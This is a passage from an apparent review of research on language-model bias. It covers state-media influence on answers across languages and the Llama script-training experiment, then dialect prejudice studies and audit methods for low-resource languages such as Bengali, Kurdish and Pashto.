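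The researchers also asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. If models were simply vaguer or more polite in some languages, the same pattern should have appeared, but it generally did not, although answers in the languages of less free countries were also somewhat more favourable to China. Comparing with Spanish or Chinese instead of English gave similar results, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese, so the pattern does not come only from critical reporting in English. The pattern also held for most other measures of media freedom.

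The pattern was weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models. The researchers attribute this to Claude's tendency to avoid judging politicians. The choice of leaders may also have contributed. For most countries, half of the leaders were opposition figures, whom a state-controlled press has little reason to praise.

### Other explanations for the language gap

The gap between Chinese and English answers could also arise in post-training. If developers use mostly English examples to teach a model how to discuss politics, the model may follow them less consistently in Chinese. In their reply to the referees, Waight and colleagues pointed to research in which post-training in one language carried over to others. They also noted that the gap remains after post-training, which should have reduced it if, as they suspect, developers' values generally do not favour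 authoritarian governments. But in their Llama experiment, Chinese instruction examples weakened the effect, which suggests that the language of post-training matters and could account for part of the gap in commercial models.

A model might also give answers that the user is likely to prefer. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models adapt their political answers to the user's apparent politics, and a question in Chinese suggests that the user is Chinese. Comparing languages cannot separate this effect from the influence of news. Researchers could test it by asking in English while mentioning a home in Beijing, and asking in Chinese while mentioning a home in Toronto. If the answers changed with the stated home and not the language, the model would be responding to the user.

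Neither explanation fits the Llama experiment well. All the copies answered the same questions in the same language after the same instruction tuning, so only the extra text can explain why the one trained on scripts became the most favourable. The experiment therefore shows that training on scripts can make a model more favourable, and the language comparison shows a pattern that such training would produce. It is unknown how much of the gap in commercial models this effect explains.

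One referee thought the results unsurprising because models are known to reflect their training data and earlier work had already found political differences between languages. Waight and colleagues replied that models share most of their internal workings across languages, so a difference tied to one language could not be assumed. They see their contribution as measuring the influence and linking it to media control. That is fair, because the earlier studies they discuss compared models' answers without tracing state text in a training corpus.

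### Language models as judges

Language models judged most of the answers in these studies, and their errors could distort the results. GPT-4o judged the GPT models' answers, and Claude Opus judged the Claude models' answers. A judge might favour the style of its own company's models, but both answers in a pair came from the same model, so this should have little effect. When Waight and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the Claude answers as well, the results were very similar.

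They also had three research assistants rate a sample of answers from the fourth study, and used these ratings to correct for the judges' errors. The corrected estimates were close to the originals. This supports the judges' ratings for China, but it doesn't test the judges on answers written in Turkmen or Tajik. In the 37-country study, GPT-4o also translated the questions and answers, so an error in its understanding of a language could affect several steps. The judge saw each pair once in English and once in the national language. For the Claude models, the pattern was weaker when the judge read the answers in the national language.

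### Newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in peer review, and by the time it appeared the companies had essentially retired the models it tested. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation tests, the comparison between languages and the press-freedom study with models current in May 2026. According to Good Authority, they used the latest ChatGPT and Claude models and added others from DeepSeek and Grok, and the findings "hold steady". The article shows GPT-5.5's answers for 38 countries, which have the same relationship with press freedom as before.

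This makes it unlikely that the original results were specific to a few early models, but it does not establish what caused them. The strongest evidence about the cause still comes from the two Llama models.

### Which languages are most exposed

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence on a model when it publishes a great deal on a subject, words its key ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. For a given country and language, the share of political text that the state wrote or shaped is:

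state share = S / (S + I + F)

A state's share of a corpus can rise even if the state publishes nothing more. In an invented example, a corpus in one language has 20,000 pages from the state, 10,000 from independent writers inside the country and 70,000 from abroad, so the state's share is 20%. If hardly anyone abroad writes in the language and only 5,000 pages come from there, the share rises to 57%. If censorship then cuts the independent domestic pages to 1,000, it rises to 77%.

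The same amount of state text makes up a larger share of a smaller corpus. Twenty thousand pages of state text would be 1% of the political text in a language with two million pages of it, but half in a language with 40,000. Paywalls at independent newspapers can also raise the state's share of a crawl, because state outlets often leave their articles free to read.

The 37-country study could not test either condition well. Every language in it had at least 70% of its speakers in one country, and the researchers excluded languages that GPT-4o translated poorly, which are likely to be among the scarcest. The sample may therefore underrepresent the most exposed languages.

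A smaller study of childhood vaccination gives some evidence on whether it matters how much a language is confined to one country. The researchers asked three models, in 56 languages, at what age children should receive each vaccine dose, and looked at the 487 cases where a country's official advice differed from that of the United States. GPT-4o gave the official local age an estimated 8% of the time when 60% of a language's speakers lived in the country, and 17% of the time when 98% did.

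Even so, when local and American advice differed, the models gave the American age between 51% and 69% of the time. A model trained on little text in a language can apparently fall back on what it learned from English. Government news in that language could therefore influence the model's answers on subjects that English sources seldom cover, while English text outweighs the local message on other subjects.

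Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments have tried to influence language models in this way, but they warn that governments now have a reason to try. This would be easiest in a language with few other publishers. Pashto is less exposed than Turkmen because its speakers are divided between Afghanistan and Pakistan and foreign broadcasters supply much of its text. The Taliban can control what Afghan newspapers print, but those newspapers would be only part of a Pashto model's training text.

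## Tests of how models treat dialect and its speakers

Researchers look for prejudice against a dialect mainly in the behaviour of finished models, because it has no fixed wording that they could trace through a corpus. They could trace China's official phrases that way because the wording hardly varies.

### The matched-guise test

Sociolinguists have used the matched-guise test since 1960 to measure attitudes that people may not admit to. As *Aligning to What?* (2025) explains, a participant hears two recordings of the same passage in different accents, or "guises", and answers questions about the speakers. The words are the same, so if listeners judge one speaker to be less intelligent, the accent is the likely reason.

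Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test for language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For each adjective, they then calculated a score:

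association = average over all pairs of log(P(adjective after dialect text) / P(adjective after standard text))

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.004 after the dialect tweet and 0.002 after the translation. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. If a second pair gives 0.003 both times, the logarithm of its ratio is 0, and the score, which is the average of the two logarithms, is about 0.35. A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more strongly with the dialect, and a negative score means the opposite.

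Hofmann and colleagues call the stereotypes these prompts reveal "covert" because the prompts never mention race. To measure overt stereotypes, they used prompts that mentioned Black or white people instead of quoting a text.

They also ran the test on 2,000 unpaired tweets in each variety. Unpaired tweets are closer to real use, since two job applicants would not post the same thoughts in different dialects, but a tweet's subject could also affect the result. The results were broadly the same as with paired tweets.

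### Adjectives, jobs and criminal trials

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The preprint of the paper, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues' *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the strongest associations:

| Who or what made the association | Five strongest adjectives |
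|---|---|
| Americans in 1933, about African Americans | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Americans in 2012, about African Americans | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, about African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, about people who write African American English | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The study covered 12 versions of five models, of which GPT-4 was the newest. The models' covert stereotypes matched human stereotypes from 1933 best and those from 2012 worst.

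Hofmann and colleagues then had the models match people to jobs. The jobs the models most strongly associated with standard English, such as professor and economist, mostly required a degree, while those they most associated with the dialect included cook, soldier and guard. The association scores explained 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

In two imaginary criminal trials, the only evidence was a text by the defendant:

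| Decision | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict, for an unspecified crime | 62.1% | 68.7% |
| Sentence to death, for murder | 22.8% | 27.7% |

The texts were the same tweets as before and were unrelated to any crime. The results therefore show how dialect affects a decision when the model has no other evidence, and a real case file might reduce the effect.

Unfamiliar spelling does not seem to fully explain the stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues also tested noisy text and other dialects, including Appalachian English, and concluded that the models' bias was not simply a response to any departure from standard English. Each of the eight grammatical and spelling features they tested separately, such as "finna" and "ain't", produced the stereotypes.

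Larger models predicted African American English better, as measured by lower perplexity, but their covert stereotypes were stronger. If the stereotypes came only from seeing too little of the dialect, they should have weakened as the models got better at predicting it.

Post-training with human feedback also did little to reduce covert stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues rated the top adjectives from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). The rating for overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had it. The rating for covert stereotypes rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that was not statistically significant. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI built GPT-3.5 on a later base model. *Aligning to What?*, however, reports unfavourable overt associations with African Americans in every model it tested.

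### Seven German dialects

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on Low German, North Frisian, Saterfrisian, Ripuarian, Rhine Franconian, Alemannic and Bavarian. It counts the two Frisian varieties as dialects, though linguists usually class them as separate languages. GPT-4o translated 50 Wikipedia articles from each variety into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

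The ten models were two sizes each of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse, plus the German model Leo-HessianAI 70B and GPT-5 Mini. Each prompt described two writers, one using a dialect and the other standard German. One version of the prompt included a passage by each writer, and the other stated only which variety each writer used.

Bui and colleagues looked for six traits that earlier research had linked to dialect speakers: careless, closed-minded, friendly, rural, temperamental and uneducated. In the association task, the model assigned ten adjectives to the two writers, five that fitted the trait and five that fitted its opposite. The score is:

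bias = share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the trait + share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit its opposite − 1

Suppose a model gives the dialect writer four adjectives meaning "uneducated" and one meaning "educated", and gives the standard writer the rest. The bias score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. A score of 0 means no systematic association, and 1 means that the model assigned every adjective according to the stereotype.

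In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a choice about them. For example, it had to send one writer to a careers fair stall hiring psychiatrists and the other to a stall hiring farmworkers. A stereotypical choice scored +1 and the reverse scored −1.

Each task had 120 results, from ten models, six traits and two versions of the prompt. All but 7 differed significantly from zero in the association task, and all but 3 in the decision task. Given dialect passages, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated" in the association task and 0.91 in the decision task, so it made the stereotypical choice more than 95% of the time in both. The results for "friendly", the one positive trait, were less consistent. In the decision task, models tended to treat dialect writers as friendly, as people do, but in the association task they more often gave them the unfriendly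 adjectives.

Even a slight preference could produce high scores, because the model had to divide the adjectives or jobs between two people and that preference could decide the answer every time. The results for "rural" are also ambiguous because German dialect speakers are more concentrated outside cities.

Naming the dialect produced more bias than showing text written in it in 70% of the significant differences in the association task and 88% of those in the decision task. This does not necessarily contradict Hofmann and colleagues' finding that overt stereotypes were milder, because they named a race, while Bui and colleagues named a dialect. Bui and colleagues point out that safety work has concentrated on racism and sexism and largely overlooked dialect.

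The naming result is also the clearest evidence that a model can learn stereotypes from what people write about dialect speakers. When a prompt describes someone as writing in Bavarian but includes no Bavarian text, the model's answer can't result from misreading the dialect. It must come from associations with the word "Bavarian" or with dialects in general.

Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. The table counts only the comparisons with a significant difference.

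| Task | Larger model more biased, dialect named | Larger model more biased, dialect shown |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 14 of 19 | 18 of 20 |
| Decision | 17 of 18 | 22 of 22 |

To test whether the models were reacting to apparent mistakes, Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect passages with standard German with about half the words randomly altered. The dialect passages produced more bias than the altered ones for every trait except "friendly". The subject of the article made little difference.

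### Rating two speakers side by side

An employer who uses a model to rank applicants might show it several at once. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judging texts together changes a model's dialect bias, using the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini) rated the tweets in each pair, first separately and then together, from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness.

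The researchers measured the difference with Cohen's d:

d = average difference between paired ratings / standard deviation of the differences

If standard tweets score 0.3 points higher for intelligence on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, d is 0.5, conventionally a medium effect.

When the models rated tweets separately, standard English scored higher on the positive traits and lower on the negative ones. Most of the effects were small or medium. "Articulation" had one of the largest, with a d of about 0.6 to 0.7, while ratings for "determination" hardly differed. When the models rated both tweets together, the gaps mostly widened, and DeepSeek-V3's average d rose by 52%. Adding dialect labels to the side-by-side test widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Without labels, other versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase, so the effect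 of side-by-side comparison may not be general.

The two tweets in each pair have the same meaning, so dialect is almost the only reason to rate them differently. Real applicants also differ in experience and qualifications, so dialect might have less effect when a model compares them. Still, an audit that gives a model one text at a time could miss some of the bias in a system that ranks people.

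Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to give each dialect tweet the same ratings as its standard version. This reduced the gap in ratings for about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately. When the model rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four of the 12 traits and widened for the other eight.

### Looking for the source of the gap

These tests measure prejudice in finished models. Yang instead looked for differences between standard and African American English at each stage from tokenizer to answer. On a test of reasoning problems in both varieties, every family of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored lower on the dialect versions.

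Yang first checked that the paired texts matched in meaning, using a separate model that scores similarity of meaning, where 1 is identical. The paired tweets scored 0.92, and unrelated texts scored 0.41.

The tokenizers split the dialect tweets into slightly more pieces, an average of 0.07 more tokens per word. Yang tested whether this caused the lower scores by making nine models read every text one character at a time. The accuracy gap between the varieties widened for five models and narrowed for four, with no significant change overall. The way a tokenizer splits a question therefore does not seem to explain the gap. But the models had all been trained on ordinary tokens, so some of the tokenizer's effects may have remained from training. Ruling those out would require training a model on characters from the start.

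All nine base models were worse at predicting the dialect versions. Their loss, which pretraining reduces, was 0.56 higher on average, corresponding to a perplexity about 75% higher (e^0.56 ≈ 1.75).

Yang then compared gradients, the changes that training on a text would make to a model's weights. Two texts' gradients have a similarity of 1 if they would change the weights in the same direction, and about 0 if the changes are unrelated. One might expect two versions of the same problem to teach a model much the same thing.

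| Compared with a problem in standard English | Average gradient similarity |
|---|---|
| A different problem in standard English | 0.57 |
| The same problem with a few letters swapped | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters missing | 0.36 |
| The same problem in African American English | 0.35 |
| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

The dialect version of a problem was less similar to the original than an unrelated standard problem was. Yang takes this as evidence that models find dialect harder to learn from. However, alternating capitals had an even larger effect without changing the words or grammar, so the measure may mostly reflect how different two texts look. The gradients also came from fully pretrained models, so they cannot show how earlier versions responded to dialect.

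The models' accuracy followed a different pattern. The dialect versions lowered it by 3.1 points, while altering characters or translating the problems lowered it by no more than 1.2. As in the German experiment, random errors did not reproduce the effect of dialect.

Yang concludes that bias accumulates at every stage. The experiments show differences at every stage, but not how much each stage contributes to the final gap. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the study cannot identify when the disparities arise.

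### Reward models

Post-training could add a prejudice of its own if the reward models that score a chatbot's answers mark dialect down.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Rule-based programs translated both prompts and answers into African American English. After translation, all 17 models chose the better answer less often, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For example, one reward model preferred the refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but preferred the answer "1234" when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

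All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, only six models significantly preferred standard English, while nine preferred African American English. The programs' translations may have sounded unnatural, since students who spoke the dialect rated one program's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The texts written by people were not ideal either, because they were mostly tweets, with no prompt for the model to judge them against.

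Yang also found inconsistent preferences, with average scores across ten reward models favouring standard English on algorithm problems and African American English on logic and planning. Reward models therefore seem to respond to dialect, but these studies do not show a general preference for standard English in human-written text.

The reward models in Mire and colleagues' study also gave higher scores to answers in standard English when the question was in dialect. That might push a chatbot towards standard English, but it is not clear that dialect speakers would object. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English.

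### American and British English

American and British English both have the backing of governments, schools and newspapers, so a model that favours one is probably not repeating a stigma against speakers of the other. Comparing them is therefore a useful test of the effect of frequency alone. *Which English Do LLMs Prefer?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compares the two in training text, tokenizers and answers.

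Researchers counted how often the words in 1,813 American and British pairs, such as "color" and "colour" or "vacation" and "holiday", appeared in six corpora. The American share was 73% to 87% for spelling and 61% to 75% for vocabulary. To include grammar and phrasing, they looked up short phrases in Google Books and compared how often American and British books used them. By this measure, 72% to 80% of the texts in each corpus leaned American.

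Most of the nine tokenizers split British spellings into about 3% to 5% more tokens than their American equivalents, and all of them split British vocabulary into 13% to 19% more. Some of this difference could be due to length, because British forms such as "colour", "travelling" and "programme" have more letters.

Nayeem and Rafiei then asked ten models factual questions that contained none of the words on their list, once without specifying a variety of English and once asking for British English.

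| Model | Answers that leaned American, by default | When asked for British English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74% | 70% |

The default figures are close to the American share of the corpora, as one would expect if models reproduce the proportions in their training text. This match is only suggestive, because developers have not disclosed the training data of several of these models. Telling the bigger models to use British English had a large effect, so a model that defaults to American English may still be able to write British English.

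### Recognising nine kinds of English

*DialectLLM* includes a benchmark, DialectLLM-Bench, that tests whether models can identify American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. In a second task, models choose the reply that suits the user's dialect. Language models wrote the conversations following rules that native linguists had checked. The best of the 17 models averaged about 70% on each task. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the dialect in about 70% of conversations and Qwen3-8B in about 33%. All the models date from 2025, so these scores may understate what the latest ones can do.

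Canadian English was especially difficult:

| Model | Identified Canadian English correctly | Called it American |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15% | 69% |

Canadian spelling mixes British "colour" with American "organize", so a model that relies on only one clue will often be wrong. Models also tended to label Philippine English as American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British. These errors favour the varieties with the most text online, as do the errors of language identifiers that mistake a dialect for the standard language. In one version of the data, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters did worse than a program that always answered "British".

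Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on about 1% of the training examples raised its accuracy at choosing replies in single-turn conversations to 47%, and using 10% raised it to 93%. A shortage of suitable examples is therefore a plausible cause of the low scores, though the same process produced the training and test conversations, so they share patterns specific to it.

A chatbot that recognises a dialect should not necessarily copy it. The linguists judged that models should avoid up to 90% of a dialect's listed grammatical features in their replies. Native speakers of six dialects preferred replies with fewer of these features in 81% of comparisons.

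### What could connect these results to news

None of these experiments varied the amount of news in the training text, and the test texts were mostly tweets, Wikipedia articles, reasoning problems and chatbot conversations. News in the training text could still contribute to a dialect gap.

Edited articles contain little dialect, so a model trained mainly on them would see few examples of it. This fits the higher perplexity on African American English, the default to American English and the confusion over Canadian English. It does not explain why naming a German dialect produces more bias than showing text written in it, or why prejudice grows as models get better at predicting dialect. The Arabic experiment with CAMeLBERT also showed that a model trained on standard text can do well on dialect when it has enough labelled examples.

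The other possibility is that models learn stereotypes from what people write about dialect speakers. Hofmann and colleagues suggest one source, online parodies of African American English, but do not trace the prejudice to particular texts. News could be another source if, for instance, reporters correct a politician's grammar but quote a suspect's dialect word for word.

Nearly half of RoBERTa's training text was news, a much larger share than in the general web text used to train GPT-2 and T5. Yet when Hofmann and colleagues tested these three models, all of them associated the same five adjectives most strongly with African American English: dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant and lazy. This suggests that a model can learn these stereotypes without a news-heavy corpus, but the three models differ in too many other ways to tell whether news strengthened or weakened the stereotypes.

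A training experiment could test whether a model's difficulty understanding dialect and its prejudice against dialect speakers have different sources in news text. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a news archive, a second on the archive without its quotations in dialect, and a third on the archive without its articles about dialect speakers, replacing the missing text with other news. The sources would be different if the second copy understood dialect less well than the first and the third was less prejudiced than the first.

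## Audit methods for low-resource languages

An auditor of an English model can use existing dialect classifiers, political ratings of news outlets and large sets of labelled examples. These are scarce or missing in most other languages. *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (Das, Guha and colleagues, 2024) cites a count by Joshi and colleagues in which English had hundreds of times the resources of Bengali, although the two languages have similar numbers of speakers.

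### What is missing

A dialect classifier needs labelled sentences, and even thousands may not be enough. In *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for several groups of dialects. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.84 with 18,000 training sentences in 18 Arabic dialects, but the best score was only 0.60 with 14,647 sentences in four Swiss German dialects. Two small chatbot-style models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.2, did worse on both, so asking such a model to label dialects is a poor substitute for a trained classifier.

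Many dialects have no settled spelling. Two people may write the same spoken word differently, and a program that compares texts will count the spellings as different words.

Few countries have outlet ratings like those AllSides publishes for American news. A language model could supply ratings, but it may have the slant that the audit is meant to detect. *Read Between the Lines* (Lia, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Prama and Islam, who found that most models rated left-leaning sources in Bangladesh as more credible.

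Reliable judges are also hard to find. A language model that understands a dialect poorly will probably be a poor judge of text in it.

### Reading a hundred lines

The simplest check is to have people read a random sample of the corpus. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to do this for five public collections of web text. The volunteers read up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language corpora and marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all, with extra codes for short phrases, boilerplate and bad translations.

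Fifteen of the 205 samples contained no correct sentences. The problems were worst in small languages, and an overall average can hide this. In the multilingual collection mC4, 93% of lines were correct when each language counted in proportion to its size, but only 72% when all counted equally.

Each sample took between two minutes and two hours to audit. Volunteers who did not know a language used dictionaries and web searches. These are often enough to spot text in the wrong language, but telling two dialects of Pashto apart would require a Pashto speaker.

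The volunteers' codes did not cover dialect or publisher. An auditor could add both but would then need a larger sample. If a dialect makes up 1% of a corpus, a random sample of 100 lines will miss it 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), while 300 lines will miss it 5% of the time. Edited news needs an even larger sample because many lines contain no regional features. If only one line in five has any, speakers must read 500 lines to find about 100 they can classify.

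### Looking for regional differences without labels

In *Regional Bias in Monolingual English Language Models*, Lyu, Dost and colleagues (2024) propose a method that does not strictly require labelled data. They examine word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words. In BERT, an English model from 2018, they found subtle differences between regions where English is the first language. They give New Zealand as an example of a region with few datasets.

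They also report that a model tends to do about equally well on datasets with similar language, but may do better or worse when the language differs. A good score on a standard benchmark therefore may not carry over to text from New Zealand.

For a Pashto model, this comparison could help an auditor decide which regions most need labelled data. It requires text from each region and access to the model's embeddings. However, a difference in embeddings is not necessarily a dialect difference, let alone an unfair one. For example, newspapers in Peshawar and Kandahar may use the word for "border" in different contexts because they report on different events. New Zealand English is close to varieties with enormous amounts of text, so the method may work less well for a language with little text in any variety.

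### Tokenisation parity and information parity

With parallel texts, meaning the same content in two languages or dialects, an auditor can calculate two simple ratios. Kanjirangat and colleagues use English as the reference:

tokenisation parity = tokens in the text / tokens in its English version

information parity = −log P(English version) / −log P(text)

The tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual model, had a tokenisation parity of 1.26 for German and 2.19 for Kannada, meaning that the Kannada text took more than twice as many tokens as the English.

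The text's total surprisal, −log P, measures how low a probability the model assigns to the whole text. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the probability. If the English version has a surprisal of 40 bits and the other version 50, information parity is 40/50, or 0.8. A higher value means the model predicts the other version better relative to the English one.

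Kanjirangat and colleagues tested whether these ratios correlate with performance on real tasks. If the ratios work as intended, the correlations in the first column should be negative and those in the second positive. The researchers could not calculate information parity for mBERT, which predicts hidden words.

| Task | Model | Correlation with tokenisation parity | Correlation with information parity |
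|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer in a text | mBERT | −0.94 | – |
| | Phi-3.5 | −0.83 | 0.62 |
| | Llama 3.2 | −0.53 | 0.10 |
| Sorting texts by topic | mBERT | −0.61 | – |
| | Phi-3.5 | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| | Llama 3.2 | −0.72 | 0.69 |
| Identifying dialects | mBERT | 0.48 | – |
| | Phi-3.5 | 0.64 | −0.41 |
| | Llama 3.2 | −0.38 | 0.27 |

For dialect identification, the correlations had the opposite signs for two of the three models. Kanjirangat and colleagues suggest that small word fragments give a model useful clues to dialect spellings, even if it does not understand them. But with only five dialect datasets, these correlations could easily be due to chance.

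The other correlations are weaker evidence about dialect than they seem. The 24 varieties in the question-answering test belong to five languages. mBERT scored between 0.765 and 0.778 on all seven varieties of Arabic but about 0.1 on both varieties of Korean, so nearly all the variation is between languages. A correlation can also reverse within a group of languages. Phi-3.5's topic scores had a correlation of −0.68 with tokenisation parity overall, but 0.87 among well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet and 0.88 among low-resource languages in other scripts. Each of those groups had fewer than ten languages.

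An auditor interested in dialect should use the standard variety, rather than English, as the baseline. Tokenisation parity requires only the tokeniser and takes seconds to compute, but it does not measure anything the model has learned. Information parity does, but it requires the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

### The same questions in nine dialects

Parity ratios cannot show whether a model gives dialect speakers worse answers. *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (Sami, Sumit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 questions, each asked in standard Bengali and nine regional dialects, for a total of 4,000 versions. A language model drafted most of the dialect versions, and native speakers corrected them. The team recruited 37 speakers, including eight for the Chittagong dialect but only one for Barishal.

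Nineteen open models answered the standard and dialect versions of each question in standard Bengali. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each model's answer to a dialect question with its answer to the standard version. It awarded up to 3 points for understanding the question, 2.5 for correctness, 2 for completeness, 1.5 for clarity and 1 for suitable length. People rechecked the scores when Gemini reported low confidence.

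Average scores ranged from 7.68 out of 10 for the Tangail dialect, which is close to standard Bengali, to 5.44 for Chittagong, which is very different from it. Larger models did not always score higher. On Chittagong questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 8.32 and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 5.12.

Asking for answers in standard Bengali was sensible because the judge did not have to assess answers with unsettled spelling. However, the judge was told which answer was to the dialect question and asked whether it showed bias, which could have lowered the scores. The study also lacked a baseline score for two answers to the same standard question, so some of the 2.3 points lost on Tangail may have nothing to do with dialect. The gap between Tangail and Chittagong is better evidence because both dialects went through the same process.

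Sami and colleagues also point out that a model equally wrong in both varieties would appear unbiased. An auditor should therefore report the share of correct answers in each variety as well.

### Why standard translation scores fail on dialect

Sami and colleagues also tested ways to score machine translation into dialect. BLEU, the usual score, counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one. Word error rate is the number of words one would have to change, add or delete to turn the machine translation into the human one, divided by the number of words in the human one.

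Word error rate and BLEU both depend on spacing, which varies in informal Bengali. People write *bhala lage na* ("does not feel good") as three words or as one. If the human translator used three words and the program used one, the program's output counts as one wrong word and two missing words. The word error rate is then 100% and BLEU counts no matching words, although the two versions sound the same.

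Native speakers scored 125 translations without seeing the automatic scores. The researchers compared the two using correlation (r) and Lin's concordance coefficient:

concordance = 2rσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two sets of scores, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. Concordance falls when one set of scores is consistently lower or more spread out than the other, even if both rank the translations in the same order.

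| Automatic score | Correlation with speakers | Concordance with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B as judge | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| ChrF, which compares letter sequences | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| BLEU | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Word error rate | −0.40 | −0.16 |

Sami and colleagues conclude that the traditional scores fail and that model judges should replace them. They are right when it comes to rating how good a translation is, but ChrF did about as well as the model judges at identifying the better of two translations. ChrF also costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. The 95% interval around Gemma's correlation runs from about 0.38 to 0.64, so the differences between the top three are uncertain.

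The model judges also struggled with spelling. One Noakhali translation spelled the dialect's word for "one" differently, though the pronunciation was the same. A speaker gave it 10 out of 10, while Gemma gave it 7 and GPT-OSS gave it 6. Gemma's concordance with speakers was 0.73 for the Mymensingh dialect but only 0.19 for Noakhali, though each figure comes from just 25 translations. An auditor who relied on such a judge could mistake the judge's difficulty with Noakhali for a fault in the translations.

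### Dialect text from films

Newspapers contain little dialect, so test material often has to come from elsewhere. Existing Kurdish corpora consist mostly of journalism, and "Standard Central Kurdish" broadly means the language of the press. *Language and Speech Technology for Central Kurdish Varieties* (Ahmadi, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) presents CORDI, a corpus of 186,038 utterances in the speech of six cities in Iraq and Iran, taken from 311 films and television episodes. Thirty-six volunteers transcribed it over ten months, spending about four minutes on each minute of footage.

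Native speakers then translated 300 of the sentences into standard Central Kurdish, four city varieties and English. This let Ahmadi and colleagues test translation systems on the same content in each variety. The table gives BLEU scores (higher is better) for translation into English.

| Variety | Meta's NLLB | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.4 | 22.4 |
| Sulaymaniyah (Iraq) | 10.6 | 22.7 |
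| Erbil (Iraq) | 10.4 | 21.2 |
| Mahabad (Iran) | 7.1 | 18.6 |
| Sanandaj (Iran) | 6.5 | 15.6 |

BLEU is more useful here than for Bengali because the translations are in English, which has settled spelling. Both systems did worst on the two Iranian varieties. On a list of common words and word parts, Mahabad in Iran matches the standard more often than Erbil in Iraq does (59% against 44%), so distance from the standard does not fully explain the gap. Speakers in Iran borrow more words from Persian, while those in Iraq borrow more from Arabic. The systems may have learned mainly from Iraqi text.

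CORDI can also be used to train a dialect classifier. The researchers' own classifier identified the city correctly for 76% of test utterances. By their counts, it recognised 92% of utterances from Sulaymaniyah, which supplied most of the corpus, but only 20% of those from Kalar. It labelled most of the Kalar utterances as Sulaymaniyah. Unless corrected for these errors, dialect counts from the classifier would overstate the share of the largest variety.

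Scripted dialogue also only approximates everyday speech. Some actors may not be native speakers of the dialect they use, and the transcripts follow standard Kurdish spelling rules, which hide some differences in pronunciation.

### Labelling news as for or against the government

A political audit of a corpus needs a way to label articles. Lia and colleagues built BanglaBias, a test set for this task, from 200 Bangla articles about 46 disputed events between 2013 and 2025. Two annotators labelled each article as government-leaning, critical of the government or neutral, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 73.5% of the articles. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.57 out of a maximum of 1.

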